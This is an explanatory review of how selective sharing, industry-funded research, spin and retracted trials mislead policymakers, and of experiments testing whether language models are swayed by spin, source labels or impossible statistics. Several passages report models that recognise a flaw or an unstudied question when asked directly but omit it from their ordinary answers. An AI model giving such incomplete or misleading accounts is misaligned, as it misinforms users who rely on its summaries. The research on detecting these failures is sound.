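1. Scientists who think B is probably better try it a fixed number of times. The others use A and learn nothing new about B.
2. Scientists share their results with the colleagues they are linked to, and everyone updates their credence.
3. Policymakers, who do no research, update on the results of the scientists they listen to and on whatever the propagandist sends them.

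Policymakers begin sceptical of B, with credences below 0.5. The propagandist sees every scientist's results and wants policymakers to prefer A. The simulation stops when all the scientists favour A or all are more than 99% sure that B is better.

Everyone updates by Bayes' rule, which multiplies the odds of a hypothesis by how much better it predicts the evidence than its rival does. Suppose B succeeds 60% of the time if it is the better action and 40% if it is the worse one. Each success is then 0.6/0.4, or 1.5, times as likely if B is better, and each failure is 1.5 times as likely if B is worse. After a study with s successes and f failures:

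new odds = old odds × 1.5^(s − f)

For example, a policymaker might give B a 25% chance of being better, or odds of 1 to 3. Ten scientists each try B ten times, and the policymaker listens to two of them, who both report six successes. Each report multiplies the odds by 1.5², or 2.25, so the policymaker's credence rises to 63%. Two of the other scientists, by chance, had only four and three successes. If the propagandist then forwards those two studies, the credence falls to 13%. If the policymaker had seen all ten studies, with 60 successes in 100 attempts, it would have risen to 99.9%.

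Weatherall and colleagues call this strategy selective sharing. Nobody in the example has faked a result or withheld a study from publication. In their second strategy, biased production, the propagandist runs its own studies of B with the scientists' methods but publishes only those in which B does badly.

With selective sharing, policymakers often became nearly certain that A was better while the scientists correctly settled on B. Policymakers who listened to more scientists were harder to mislead. But enlarging the scientific community often did not help if policymakers still listened to the same number of scientists, because a larger community also produces more results that favor A by chance, which the propagandist can forward. With biased production, a larger community always helped, because the propagandist had to fund its own research to get such results.

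In each round of the scientific debate, the scientists' reports pull policymakers towards B on average, and the propagandist's reports pull them towards A. If the propagandist's pull is stronger, a longer debate leaves policymakers further from the truth. If it is weaker, the propagandist can only delay policymakers in reaching the truth.

Some of the propagandist's power comes from repetition, because a policymaker can hear about the same study from both its author and the propagandist and count it twice. When Weatherall and colleagues removed this double counting, the propagandist had less influence, particularly over policymakers who listened to many scientists, but the overall pattern was similar.

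In another version of the model, a well-meaning journalist replaces the propagandist and reports one result for each side in every round. Policymakers still move towards the truth, but much more slowly than when the journalist reports everything. An AI research assistant that balanced each favourable study with an unfavourable one could have the same effect.

### Why small studies help the propagandist

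The propagandist needs studies in which the better action happens to do worse. If B succeeds 60% of the time, the chance that a study of ten patients shows fewer than five successes is the sum of the chances of zero, one, two, three and four:

0.0001 + 0.0016 + 0.0106 + 0.0425 + 0.1115 ≈ 0.17

In a study of 50 patients, the chance of fewer than 25 successes is about 0.06. Dividing the same number of patients into small studies also produces five times as many studies. The table shows what a propagandist could expect from 1,000 patients treated with B.

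| How the patients are divided | Chance that a study misleads | Misleading studies expected | Excess of failures over successes in those studies |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 studies of 1 | 0.40 | 400 | 400 |
| 100 studies of 10 | 0.17 | 17 | 47 |
| 20 studies of 50 | 0.06 | 1 | 5 |
| 1 study of 1,000 | almost 0 | 0 | 0 |

The last column matters because a misleading study of 50 usually carries more weight than a misleading study of ten. Even allowing for this, the studies of ten give the propagandist about ten times as much misleading evidence. Weatherall and colleagues conclude that a propagandist with a fixed budget should run the smallest studies it can. In practice, few readers would take a one-patient study seriously, which limits the strategy.

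A large effect is harder to hide. If B succeeded 70% of the time, only about 5% of ten-patient studies would mislead.

Small studies do little harm to a reader who has all of them. A meta-analysis of all 100 ten-patient studies would include about 600 successes and 400 failures, the same as the single large study. Weatherall and colleagues therefore recommend that funders pay for a few large studies, or that scientists combine small ones before publishing, so that a propagandist can't pick the unlucky ones.

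### Readers who allow for selection

The policymakers in the simulation follow Bayes' rule, but they treat the propagandist's studies as if they were a random sample. Suppose a policymaker who received the same two studies also knew that ten scientists had tested B and that the propagandist forwards every unfavourable result. That policymaker would expect about 1.7 unfavourable studies if B succeeds 60% of the time and about 6.3 if it succeeds 40% of the time, so receiving only two would be good evidence for B.

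To make this correction, readers need to know how many studies exist, which a trial registry can show. Weatherall and colleagues agree that readers might adjust for filtered evidence, but warn that some seemingly sensible ways of discounting unreliable sources lead to lasting polarisation.

They describe their simulation as showing how propaganda could "potentially" work, and argue that, together with the historical record, it gives strong reasons to think the tobacco industry's strategy was an important cause of delay. The simulation is a counterexample to the claim that accurate studies cannot mislead careful people. It does not estimate how long the delay was, because its settings do not come from data on smoking.

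### Funding researchers whose methods already suit the company

A company can also change what the scientists themselves conclude. *Experimentation by Industrial Selection* (Holman and Bruner, 2017) starts from a medical disaster. Around 1980, cardiologists disagreed about how to test drugs for irregular heartbeats. A group at Harvard measured deaths, which took years. Joel Morganroth and Robert Winkle measured whether a drug suppressed the irregular beats. This took days or weeks and made the drugs look effective.

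Drug companies funded the second approach, and it gradually became standard, even among researchers without industry money. When Winkle found signs of deadly side effects and began more rigorous studies, the companies cancelled his contracts. In 1989 a large randomised trial showed that the drugs increased deaths. Holman and Bruner cite an estimate that the drugs had killed tens of thousands of people, if not hundreds of thousands.

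Morganroth recommended the same methods before and after receiving industry money, so there is little sign that the money changed his mind. The money let him and others like him publish more, write textbooks and sit on government advisory panels. Holman and Bruner call this industrial selection. They argue that it requires researchers who disagree about methods, a system that rewards productivity, and a company that can choose whom to fund.

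In their simulation, 20 researchers compare a drug with no treatment. Patients do well 50% of the time without the drug and 45% with it. Each researcher's method has a randomly drawn bias, so some methods make the drug look better than it is and others make it look worse. The company funds every researcher whose method overstates the drug's success rate by more than a set margin, such as three percentage points. Funded researchers run more trials, but the money doesn't change their beliefs or methods.

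The funding still changes the field, because colleagues see more data from the funded researchers and newcomers are more likely to learn their methods. When a researcher leaves, the replacement copies an existing researcher's method, chosen with probability proportional to the number of trials each researcher runs. Suppose ten researchers each run 75 trials a round, and two of them use methods that flatter the drug. A newcomer has a 20% chance of learning a flattering method. If the company pays those two for 100 extra trials each, they run 350 of the 950 trials, and the chance rises to 37%.

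Company funding made the researchers less likely to agree on the better option, and more funding strengthened this effect. The effect disappeared when all the researchers used the same methods, because the company then had no basis for choosing among them. Public funding based on merit also made the problem worse, since the most productive researchers were often those with company money. Public funding helped when the agency ignored company-funded trials in judging productivity.

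Fernández Pinto and Fernández Pinto (2023), in *Epistemic diversity and industrial selection bias*, object that the company in this simulation knows in advance how far each researcher's method will favour its drug. No real company has that information. In their own version, the company learns by trial and error, becoming more likely to fund a researcher again after a favourable result. The company could still move the scientists towards the wrong conclusion, and did so more easily when their methods varied more. Adding a funder that chose researchers at random made this harder. Fernández Pinto and Fernández Pinto also doubt that a public agency could reliably identify company-funded work, because disclosure is often poor.

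*The Risks of Industry Influence in Tech Research* (2025) lists similar mechanisms in information technology research, including selective publishing and the funding and promotion of selected researchers. It notes that these mechanisms do not usually involve fraud.

The two simulations suggest that listening to more scientists protects a policymaker from selective sharing, because the full set of results is sound, but gives much less protection from industrial selection, which biases the full set. For example, an AI research assistant that read every paper on heart rhythm drugs in 1985 would have found many honest studies that measured the wrong outcome.

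### When retrieving more papers makes the answer worse

Publication bias can also turn more reading into a disadvantage, as Sun and Guo (2026) argue in *When More Evidence Hurts*. They suppose that each paper about a useless treatment has a probability of 0.5 + b of reporting a benefit, because journals prefer positive results. A simple system counts papers and answers "beneficial" if more than half are positive. After t papers, its chance of being wrong is approximately:

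Φ(b√t / σ), where σ = √((0.5 + b)(0.5 − b))

Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, which converts a number of standard deviations into a probability. If 60% of papers are positive (b = 0.1), the system is wrong about 74% of the time after ten papers, 82% after 20 and 98% after 100. A larger sample reduces the influence of chance, so the result converges on the skewed average.

Sun and Guo tested an AI system that reads PubMed abstracts in steps and revises its answer after each one. They gave it 140 questions from Cochrane reviews, half about treatments that work and half about treatments with no effect. When they raised the limit from three steps to 20, the share of questions on which the system reached the right answer and then abandoned it rose from 7.9% to 15.7%. In a separate comparison, the language model Claude Sonnet correctly answered 42.9% of the no-effect questions from memory,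 but only 31.4% after receiving ten abstracts.

This is some of the most direct evidence that a skewed literature affects AI answers, but there are reasons for caution. More steps give a system more chances to find a right answer and to lose it, so the first measure tends to rise anyway. Accuracy on the no-effect questions fell from 47.1% to 40.0%, a difference of only five questions out of 70.

Some of the early right answers may also have been luck. A similar system that stopped after one retrieval got 98.6% of the no-effect questions right and only 15.7% of the others, which suggests it answered "no effect" whenever it had little evidence. The test did not include unpublished trials or record who paid for the published ones, so publication bias is a plausible but unproven explanation for the errors.

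### The null result gap and the amplification index

Chauhan (2026), in *Dead Science Walking*, tries to express the bias of a whole AI pipeline as a single number. The paper covers publication bias in general, not sponsorship, and focuses on "AI scientists", systems that generate hypotheses, test them and write up the results. It starts from the null result gap, the share of hypotheses that the literature presents as successful minus the share that are true or replicate.

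Chauhan assumes that psychology papers present about 92% of hypotheses as successful. In a well-known project, about 36% of 100 psychology studies replicated, so the gap is 0.92 − 0.36, or 0.56. Chauhan roughly estimates the gap at 0.60 for drug discovery and 0.35 for cancer biology.

The amplification index is meant to show how much an AI system adds to this gap. It is the product of three multipliers, one each for retrieving papers, generating text and evaluating the output:

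1.4 × 1.3 × 1.2 = 2.18

Chauhan did not measure any of these multipliers in an AI scientist. They are assumptions, loosely based on related studies:

- **Retrieval (1.4).** The main source is Franco, Malhotra and Simonovits (2014), in *Publication bias in the social sciences*, who followed 221 studies and found that strong results were 40 percentage points more likely to be published than null ones. This concerns what journals print, not what a search engine returns. The null result gap already reflects it, so using it again risks counting the same bias twice. Chauhan also cites evidence that abstracts tend to leave out negative findings, which is more relevant to searching.
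- **Generation (1.3).** The basis is a study of how often language models broaden the conclusions of papers they summarise. A broader claim is not necessarily a more favourable one. "The drug caused nausea in this trial" could become "the drug causes nausea".
- **Evaluation (1.2).** Chauhan relies on findings that language models acting as judges prefer longer answers and are swayed by the order in which they see them. Neither is a preference for positive results.

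Chauhan calls the values first-order estimates and shows that lower ones still give amplification (1.2 × 1.15 × 1.1 is 1.52, and 1.1 × 1.1 × 1.1 is 1.33). But the definition requires every multiplier to be at least 1, so the conclusion that AI amplifies the bias is partly built into the model, and the index could never show an AI system reducing it.

Chauhan multiplies the original gap of 0.56 by the index of 2.18 to get 1.22, and explains that this is not a probability. However, if 36% of the hypotheses are true, the gap cannot exceed 0.64, or 1.14 times the original, even when the system presents every hypothesis as successful. The index is more useful as a list of places to look for bias than as an estimate of its size.

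### Measuring bias at the input and output of each stage

Researchers would have to measure the bias in what enters and leaves each stage to turn such a model into evidence about AI. Suppose 60 of 100 published trials favour a drug. An assistant retrieves 20 of the trials, and 15 of those (75%) are favourable, so retrieval multiplies the favourable share by 75/60, or 1.25. Its report presents 14 of the 20 (70%) as favourable, so writing multiplies the share by 70/75, or 0.93. Together, the two stages multiply the favourable share by 1.17, with writing undoing some of the bias from retrieval.

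Researchers have done parts of this for other kinds of bias. *Generalization Bias in Large Language Model Summarization of Scientific Research* (Peters and Chin-Yee, 2025), the study behind Chauhan's 1.3, found broad conclusions in 54% of 200 abstracts and in 70.5% of GPT-4 Turbo's summaries of them, a ratio of 1.31. Claude 2's summaries contained broad conclusions 52.5% of the time, a ratio of 0.97, which was not significantly different from the abstracts. Both models are long out of date, but the comparison shows that a multiplier need not exceed 1.

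*Language Models Make New Research Sound Old* (Zyskind, 2026) tested newer models on 40 research questions that nobody had yet answered in print. When asked for a yes-or-no judgement, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra correctly classed 98% of them as unstudied. Only 8% of its ordinary answers, which were based on the same retrieved papers, plainly stated that the question was unstudied. Since the papers and the model were the same, most of the distortion must have entered when the model wrote its answer.

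In *Style over Substance?*, Macharla Vasu, Joshi and colleagues (2026) studied the evaluation stage by having a language model rewrite 504 conference papers in more confident and more hesitant wording without changing the scientific content. AI reviewers preferred the confident versions. A similar test could compare positive and null results of equal quality. Chauhan proposes such experiments and a score for how well AI systems handle retracted papers.

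Testing for sponsorship bias would also require calculating the multipliers separately for company-funded and independent trials. A multiplier of 1.2 for company-funded trials and 1.0 for equally good independent ones would be evidence that an assistant favoured sponsors. The choice of topic also matters, because an assistant's multiplier can't rise much if most published results already look positive. In the older antidepressant trials, 94% of them did, so even an assistant that reported every trial as a success would have a multiplier of only 1.06.

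## Experiments on how language models weigh spin and source

Researchers can test whether a language model favours sponsors by giving it two versions of a text that differ only in one detail, such as how flattering the conclusion is or who funded the work. If the model's answers differ consistently between the versions, that detail is the cause. Most experiments of this kind have varied the amount of spin or the identity of a source, and few have varied the funder.

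### Thirty cancer trials with and without spin

In *Caught in the Web of Words*, Yun, Zhang and colleagues (2025) gave 22 language models 30 pairs of abstracts from cancer trials. Isabelle Boutron and colleagues had prepared the pairs for a 2014 experiment on human experts. In all 30 trials, the treatment made no statistically significant difference to any primary outcome, but the published abstract overstated its benefits. Boutron's team wrote a second version of each abstract without the spin, within 25 words of the original's length. They also replaced drug names with labels such as "treatment A" so that readers could not rely on what they already knew about a drug.

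One of the trials compared how long two breast cancer treatments kept the disease from progressing. The hazard ratio was 0.92, meaning that the disease progressed at an 8% lower rate with treatment A. But the confidence interval ran from 0.74 to 1.14, so there may have been no difference. The original abstract concluded that treatment A was "at least as effective" as the other treatment, while the rewritten abstract concluded that it was "not more effective".

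Yun and colleagues first asked the models whether each abstract contained spin. Half of the abstracts did, so guessing would be right 50% of the time. The models averaged 67% accuracy. Claude 3.5 Sonnet did best, at 97%, followed by GPT-4o Mini at 85%. Models trained specifically on medical text averaged only 63%, and some models gave the same answer for every abstract.

The models then rated, from 0 to 10, how likely the treatment was to benefit patients. Spin raised their ratings by 3.38 points on average, compared with 0.71 points for the human experts in the 2014 experiment. All 22 models were more affected than the experts, including those that had detected spin more than 80% of the time. The experts also rated the trials with spin as less rigorous, so the flattering language may have made some experts suspicious.

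Some of the shift is reasonable, because the two versions do not always contain the same facts. For a trial of a test for cervical abnormalities, the abstract with spin gave the detection rates for women with mildly abnormal results (14.4% with the new test and 11.4% without it). The rewritten abstract gave the rates for all participants (21.8% and 19.9%), a difference that was not statistically significant. GPT-4o Mini rated the benefit at 7 for the first version and 3 for the second, and a careful person who saw only the first version would also rate the test more highly.

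But the human experts faced the same omissions, and their ratings changed much less. Models may also use more of the scale than people do, in which case a three-point gap would exaggerate how differently models and people would advise a patient.

### Plain-language summaries and prompts that reduced the effect

Yun and colleagues also had the models summarise each abstract at a ten-year-old's reading level. Three models then rated the treatments' benefits from the summaries alone. Their ratings were higher when the original abstract contained spin, by 2.47 points for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, 3.59 for GPT-4o Mini and 4.32 for OpenBioLLM 70B, a medical model.

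The summaries therefore passed the spin on, but Yun and colleagues could not tell whether the summaries added to it. Only models rated the summaries, and the size of the shift depended mostly on which model did the rating, so the size is a poor guide to how far a patient would be misled.

The researchers repeated the experiments on 150 abstracts from orthopaedics, emergency medicine and obesity research. This time GPT-4o wrote the versions without spin. The models detected spin less often (60%) and shifted their ratings less, possibly because GPT-4o's rewriting was less thorough than the experts'. The table shows how much spin raised the benefit rating under different prompts.

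| Prompt | 30 cancer pairs | 150 other pairs |
|---|---|---|
| Rate the benefit, with no mention of spin | 3.38 | 1.99 |
| Rate the benefit, given the model's own earlier verdict on spin | 2.59 | 2.00 |
| Rate the benefit, given the correct verdict on spin | 1.94 | 1.05 |
| First decide whether there is spin, then rate the benefit | 1.14 | A smaller improvement |

Asking for both judgements in one prompt worked best on the cancer abstracts and needs no outside information, so a user could try it today. But a model that rated every treatment zero would show no effect of spin either. In the cervical trial, the combined prompt lowered GPT-4o Mini's rating from 7 to 4 for the version with spin and from 3 to 2 for the one without. None of the 30 cancer trials had a significant primary result, so they can't show whether the prompt would also make a model underrate a treatment that works.

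### Newer tests on trial abstracts

Developers have since replaced all 22 models with more capable ones. Newer experiments on trial abstracts have mostly given models the narrower task of deciding whether the trial met its primary endpoint (also called the primary outcome).

In *Large Language Models for Supporting Clear Writing and Detecting Spin* (*JMIR Cancer*), Windisch (2026) tested language models on 250 cancer trials from seven leading journals. OpenAI's o1 classified 92% of the trials correctly when given only the conclusions and 97% when given the title and full abstract. GPT-4o's accuracy rose from 87% to 93% with the same added text.

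Windisch examined ten trials that o1 had called positive from the conclusions but correctly called negative from the whole abstract. Six of the ten conclusions did not mention the primary endpoint, one highlighted an improvement in a subgroup, and one mixed primary and secondary endpoints without labelling them. The last two had no obvious spin. They named the better treatment, and o1 wrongly assumed it was the new one.

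Windisch suggests that editors could use such disagreements to find conclusions that need checking, though the method would miss an abstract whose results section also misleads the model. The disagreements also show why an assistant should read beyond the conclusions, especially for sponsored trials, whose conclusions match their results less often.

A second study of the same 250 trials tested GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Flash and Claude Opus 4.5. Windisch (2026), in *Evidence Use and Identifier-Conditioned Prior Knowledge in Large Language Model Classification*, reversed the main result in each abstract, so that a successful trial appeared to have failed or vice versa. The models' answers matched the altered text 96% to 99% of the time. The models therefore relied on the abstract and not just on what they had learned about the trial, as a user would want, but they would also accept a misreported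 result if the abstract stated it clearly.

These models are much better at finding the main result than most of those Yun tested, but that does not show they resist spin. A model could correctly report that a trial missed its endpoint and still describe the drug as promising. Neither of Windisch's studies tested how beneficial the models judged the treatment to be.

Other researchers are working on ways to detect particular kinds of spin automatically. In *Detecting Spin in Clinical Trials with Large Language Models*, Ajdovec, Robnik-Šikonja and Šuster (2026) had small open models judge whether a trial's reported outcome matched its planned one. A vote among three models was right 90% of the time, but answering "no match" every time would have been right 79% of the time, and older models trained for this task did better than the vote.

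### How people discount conflicted research

Doctors do react to funding labels. In 2012, Kesselheim and colleagues surveyed 500 board-certified internists (specialists in adult medicine) about drugs tested in trials with different funders. According to *The Conflict-of-Interest Discount in the Marketplace of Ideas* (Barrios, Lancieri and colleagues, 2024), the doctors were half as willing to prescribe a drug from an industry-funded trial as one from a trial funded by the US National Institutes of Health. As with the nurses who read about a ghostwritten trial, this shows how people respond to a label, but not how much they should discount the research.

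Barrios, Lancieri and colleagues surveyed economists and a representative sample of Americans. Participants read about a research finding, rated their trust in it, and then learned of a conflict of interest. In the 2025 version of their paper, published by the National Bureau of Economic Research, they report that a conflict reduced trust by 28% on average, and they estimate that readers value a conflicted paper 39% less than an otherwise identical paper without a conflict.

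The second figure is larger because readers already suspect that some papers have conflicts of interest. Suppose half of all papers do, and that a clean paper deserves a weight of 1 and a conflicted paper 0.6. A reader who does not know which kind a paper is should give it the average weight, 0.8. If the reader then learns that it is conflicted, the weight falls by 25%, to 0.6, which is 40% below that of a clean paper.

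The estimate depends heavily on assumptions such as how common conflicts are. In the 2024 version, trust fell by a similar 30%, but the discount was 53%. That version also reports that payment size mattered less than one might expect. Trust fell by 37% when an author had received a $10,000 consulting fee and by 44% when the fee was $1 million. It fell by 52% when a company had supplied the data and kept the right to review the paper before publication.

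People may discount research with industry ties less in practice than in surveys. Barrios and colleagues cite an analysis of a University of Chicago programme that recommends important research to family doctors. The programme was 7% to 16.5% less likely to recommend articles that disclosed industry ties.

Barrios and colleagues also gave their survey questions to GPT-4o and collected 1,000 simulated responses for each scenario. The model's responses showed about the same drop in trust as the economists' and a slightly smaller drop than the general public's. The exception was a scenario about an Alzheimer's drug, where the conflict of interest lowered trust less in GPT-4o's responses than in people's. This is a concern because drug research is where funding disclosures matter most for AI research assistants.

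The simulations show that a 2024 model could lower its trust when the prompt described the conflict of interest and asked how it affected trust. They are weaker support for the survey's estimates, because a model trained on human writing may reproduce common human attitudes. They also don't show what a model does with a funding statement that nobody has pointed out, as is usual when an assistant summarises 20 papers.

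### Labels that change a model's judgement

The University of Zurich's *AI Evaluates Texts Without Bias* describes an experiment in which its researchers Federico Germani and Giovanni Spitale changed only the stated author of a text. Four models (OpenAI's o3-mini, Deepseek Reasoner, Grok 2 and Mistral) wrote statements on 24 controversial topics and then rated their agreement with the statements. When no author was given, the models' ratings matched more than 90% of the time.

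The ratings diverged once the researchers attached fictional authors to the texts. All four models agreed less with a text when its supposed author was "a person from China". On geopolitical topics such as Taiwan's sovereignty, Deepseek's agreement fell by up to 75%. Most models also agreed slightly less with texts labelled as written by another AI. The texts were opinions, not research findings, but the experiment shows that a label can lead a model to rate a sound argument lower.

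Schuster, Gautam and Markert (2026), in *Whose Facts Win?*, tested which source a model follows when two disagree. They gave 13 open models conflicting claims about invented people, places and organisations, so the models had no prior knowledge of them. Overall, the models preferred a government source to a newspaper, and both to a private individual or a social media user. Repeating the less credible source's claim could reverse the preference.

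The effect of repetition is worrying for industry research because a company can publish one trial as several papers, or pay for reviews that repeat it. An assistant might retrieve them all and give the trial too much weight. The simulated policymakers who heard of the same study from its author and from a propagandist made a similar mistake. Schuster and colleagues used additional training to reduce the effect of repetition by up to 79.2%, while keeping most of the models' original preferences between sources.

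Ashkinaze, Kurek and colleagues (2026), in *Information Discernment in Large Language Models*, found much weaker effects with real news sites. They asked 13 models, including GPT-5, questions with numerical answers, told each model that a named site had given a different figure, and measured how much the model changed its answer. The size of the change had a correlation of only 0.03 with the site's reliability and 0.07 with its popularity, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one. Larger and newer models were better at recognising when a claim would bring them closer to the truth, but no better at favouring reliable sites.

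The two results are compatible. Schuster's models had to choose between two equally plausible claims, with little besides the source to distinguish them. Ashkinaze's models already had their own answer, and the sites differed more subtly than a government agency and a stranger do. A funding statement in a real abstract appears alongside much other information, so its effect could be small even in a model that would react strongly to it in isolation.

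### Recognising a problem without acting on it

Ashkinaze and colleagues also asked the models to rate each site's reliability before they updated their answers. The models' ratings were moderately accurate (a correlation of 0.41 with published ratings). But the models followed their own ratings only loosely (0.46), so part of the problem was that they did not fully use judgements they had just made.

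Pradhan and Goley (2026), in *Trust, but Don't Verify*, found a similar gap with impossible statistics. They tested six models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.5, on invented workplace conversations in which four sources gave conflicting estimates. In one, an analyst had studied 2,400 customer accounts and reported that the company kept 75% of its customers, with a 95% confidence interval from 74.97% to 75.03%. For a simple sample of that size, the margin of error should be about:

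1.96 × √(0.75 × 0.25 / 2,400) ≈ 0.017, or 1.7 percentage points

The analyst's margin was 0.03 points, more than 50 times too small. When Pradhan and Goley showed the models this claim alone and asked for a statistical review, all six identified the flaw at least 95% of the time. In the full conversation, the models usually did not object to it. Across three such scenarios, adding impossible statistics to the analyst's message increased its influence about 74% as much as adding valid statistics did.

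Opus 4.5 questioned the interval in only 15% of its reasoning about that scenario, and in 65% of those cases it endorsed the analyst anyway. In a marketing scenario with a subtler error, the models rarely found it even when they saw the claim alone, so they failed there partly because they didn't recognize the error.

Warnings had mixed results. Pradhan and Goley scored the analyst's influence from 0 (the model stayed with the other sources) to 1 (it adopted the analyst's figure). A checklist naming the exact errors to look for reduced the influence of impossible statistics on Opus 4.5 from 0.67 to 0.28, but it also reduced the influence of valid ones from 0.68 to 0.50. Pradhan and Goley describe the general result as blanket scepticism, although for Opus the influence of impossible statistics fell more. In two of the open models, the checklist slightly increased the influence of the impossible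 figures.

A model may reach the right judgement and still leave it out of its answer. All six leading systems in Zyskind's study of unanswered research questions, including GPT-6 Astra, did this. They plainly called a question unstudied 30 to 90 percentage points less often in their ordinary answers than in their direct judgements.

Across 22 models given the same papers, more capable models judged more accurately but had larger gaps between judgement and answer (correlation 0.81). The omission was also mostly in one direction. When a question had already been studied and the models had the relevant paper, 88% to 100% of ordinary answers stated this plainly.

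Closely related papers seem to cause much of the hedging. When Zyskind replaced the closest paper with one that shared only the topic, the share of hedged answers fell from 61% to 33%. Asking the models to state their judgement first helped only a little, raising the share of clear answers from 52% to 63%, because the discussion that followed still made the judgement unclear. Zyskind got 92% clear answers with a fixed template that put the model's separate judgement at the top and corrected its description of the closest paper.

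Zyskind's questions were mostly about machine learning, and other AI models classified the answers. Still, the same thing could easily happen with funding. A model might identify industry sponsorship as a concern when asked directly, but omit it from a summary of the same trials. A tester who asks only the direct question would then overestimate how well the model protects its users.

### A clean test of funding labels

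An experimenter could measure the effect of funding with six versions of one abstract. Each version would list the drug's manufacturer, a public agency or no funder, and would describe either strong methods (concealed randomisation, blinding and nearly complete follow-up) or weak ones (no blinding and a third of the patients missing). The drug, the numerical results and the conclusion would stay the same.

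The test should use a fictional drug, because models may have memorized real trials. In Windisch's second study, models guessed the outcome correctly 63% to 67% of the time from a paper's identification code alone, compared with 58% for always guessing success. Repeating the test with perhaps 50 abstracts would give each model 300 texts to read in separate sessions.

Suppose three models rate their confidence in the result from 0 to 10. These invented scores show how the test would tell them apart.

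| Model's behaviour | Strong methods, public funding | Strong methods, industry funding | Weak methods, public funding | Weak methods, industry funding |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ignores the sponsor | 8 | 8 | 4 | 4 |
| Dismisses industry work | 8 | 3 | 4 | 3 |
| Looks at both | 8 | 7 | 4 | 2 |

The first model detects poor methods but gives no weight to who funded the trial. If its answer also omits the funder, a user has no reason to look for unpublished trials or a comparison drug chosen to favor the sponsor's product. The lack of blinding in the weak trial also gives a sponsor more room to influence the result, which the model does not account for.

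The second model gives a sound industry trial less weight than a poor public one, and it can't distinguish good industry trials from bad ones. This would be a serious mistake in medicine, where companies run many of the large, well-blinded trials. A doctor who asked such a model about a new drug tested only in industry trials might get the answer that there is no reliable evidence.

The third model lowers its rating a little for a strong industry trial and more for a weak one. Nobody knows exactly how large these reductions should be. The 39% discount measures what readers believe, and much of the measured sponsorship effect comes from missing trials and the choice of comparator, neither of which makes an individual abstract inaccurate. A rating of 8 for the strong industry trial could therefore be right if the written answer names the funder and raises the possibility of missing trials.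 The experimenter would need to score the written answer as well as the rating.

The versions with no stated funder would show whether a model penalises industry funding or rewards public funding. They would also show whether it assumes research is independent when no funder is named, which matters because most abstracts do not name one.

A further version could report that the manufacturer's drug had failed. That result goes against the company's interest, so the funding should make it more believable. A model that still discounted the result would probably be reacting to the word "industry" rather than the incentive. Economists made a similar distinction in the 2024 survey by Barrios and colleagues. Their trust rose by 4% when a finding contradicted the author's own earlier book and fell by 5% when it agreed.

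Finally, the experimenter should place the same abstracts among several others and ask a model for an ordinary summary, without mentioning funding. In a separate session, the experimenter would ask the model directly whether the funding was a concern. Comparing the two responses would show how often a model recognises the problem when asked but leaves it out of its summary.

No published experiment seems to have run this test on current models, although one may have been overlooked. Pradhan and Goley's experiment comes closest, because it varied conflicts of interest together with the quality of the methods. But the conflicts were personal stakes, such as that of an analyst who mentioned having brought in the deal under discussion, and none of the sources disclosed who had paid for a study. The main results also concern the statistics.

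## Retracted papers in reviews and AI answers

Few researchers have tested whether AI tools detect who funded a study, but many have tested whether they detect retractions. Retractions should be easier to detect because they are the strongest warning a journal can attach to a paper, and public databases record them in a form that software can check. An AI research assistant that misses them is unlikely to do better with a funding statement, which is less prominent and doesn't by itself mean that anything is wrong.

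### How a retracted result stays in use

Suppose that in 2018 a journal publishes a small trial that reports a large benefit. Reviewers pool it with four other trials in 2019, and a medical society bases a guideline on their review in 2020. In 2021 the journal learns that the trial's authors invented their data, and retracts the paper.

The journal's page now carries a retraction notice, but a copy of the trial in a university archive may not. The review still reports an average that includes the trial. The guideline cites only the review, so a doctor who checks every reference in the guideline will find no retracted papers. An AI assistant that reads the guideline could repeat its advice without retrieving the trial.

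Authors also keep citing retracted papers directly. *Retracted, but still cited* (Thornhill, 2026) matched the Retraction Watch database against an open index of citations and found 979,533 citations to retracted papers. About a third of those with a usable date (323,756) came after the retraction. Some of these authors had probably finished writing before the retraction, but the median gap between retraction and citation was 614 days, which is longer than most publishing delays.

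Citing a retracted paper is legitimate if the author says that it was retracted, but few do. Manusights (2026) lists a 2021 study by Hsiao and Schneider that examined 13,252 passages citing biomedical papers after their retraction and found that only 5.4% acknowledged the retraction.

### Retracted trials in meta-analyses

The largest study of this problem in medicine is VITALITY, which Xu, Fan and colleagues (2025) published in *The BMJ* as *Investigating the impact of trial retractions on the healthcare evidence ecosystem*. They worked in four steps:

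1. They found 1,330 retracted randomised trials in the Retraction Watch database.
2. They searched the papers citing those trials and found 847 systematic reviews that had pooled at least one of them in a meta-analysis.
3. They repeated each meta-analysis as published. For the 3,902 they could reproduce, they then removed the retracted trials and calculated the result again.
4. They searched for medical guidelines that used the most seriously affected reviews.

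| Change after removing the retracted trials | Share of meta-analyses | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| The effect changed direction | 8.4% | 6.8% to 10.1% |
| The result gained or lost statistical significance | 16.0% | 14.2% to 17.9% |
| Both of these changed | 3.9% | 2.5% to 5.2% |
| The size of the effect changed by more than half | 15.7% | 13.5% to 17.9% |

One affected review, from 2006, compared droperidol and granisetron for nausea after surgery. Across 19 trials, the risk ratio was 1.36 (1.05 to 1.77), so nausea appeared more common with droperidol. When Xu and colleagues removed the retracted trials, only three remained, and the ratio fell to 0.94 (0.67 to 1.33), which shows no clear difference between the drugs.

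Removing retracted trials reversed the direction of the result in 11.6% of the meta-analyses of harms, compared with 8.0% of those of benefits. Xu and colleagues point out that harms are rarer and fewer trials report them, so each trial has more influence on the average.

VITALITY's percentages are better evidence of how much reviews depended on retracted trials than of how much those trials distorted the results. Removing any trial from a small meta-analysis can change the result, and retracted trials typically made up a sixth of the trials in these. Xu and colleagues did not remove sound trials for comparison. Removing trials retracted for other reasons also changed the results about as often as removing those retracted for data problems.

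Xu and colleagues found 157 guidelines that used evidence from 68 badly affected reviews, but some of the guidelines did not rely on the affected results. For example, the surgical guideline that drew on the droperidol review did not use that review's finding on nausea.

Of the 847 reviews, 38.3% appeared after at least one of their trials had been retracted, so the reviewers could have found the retraction by checking. The rest appeared before any of their trials were retracted, so only a later correction could help their readers. Half of the retractions came more than 21 months after the trial's publication, and a quarter came after more than seven years. Mo, Arora and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial intelligence to enhance research integrity in evidence-based medicine*, cite a finding that only 5% of affected reviews were later corrected.

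Leading journals have the same problem, perhaps to a smaller degree. A separate 2025 study found 50 reviews in 25 leading general medical journals that included retracted studies, and 74% of those reviews were published before the retraction, according to CRESS, a French research centre. Removing the retracted studies changed the statistical significance of 18 of 173 meta-analyses (10%), according to the medical reference site GPnotebook.

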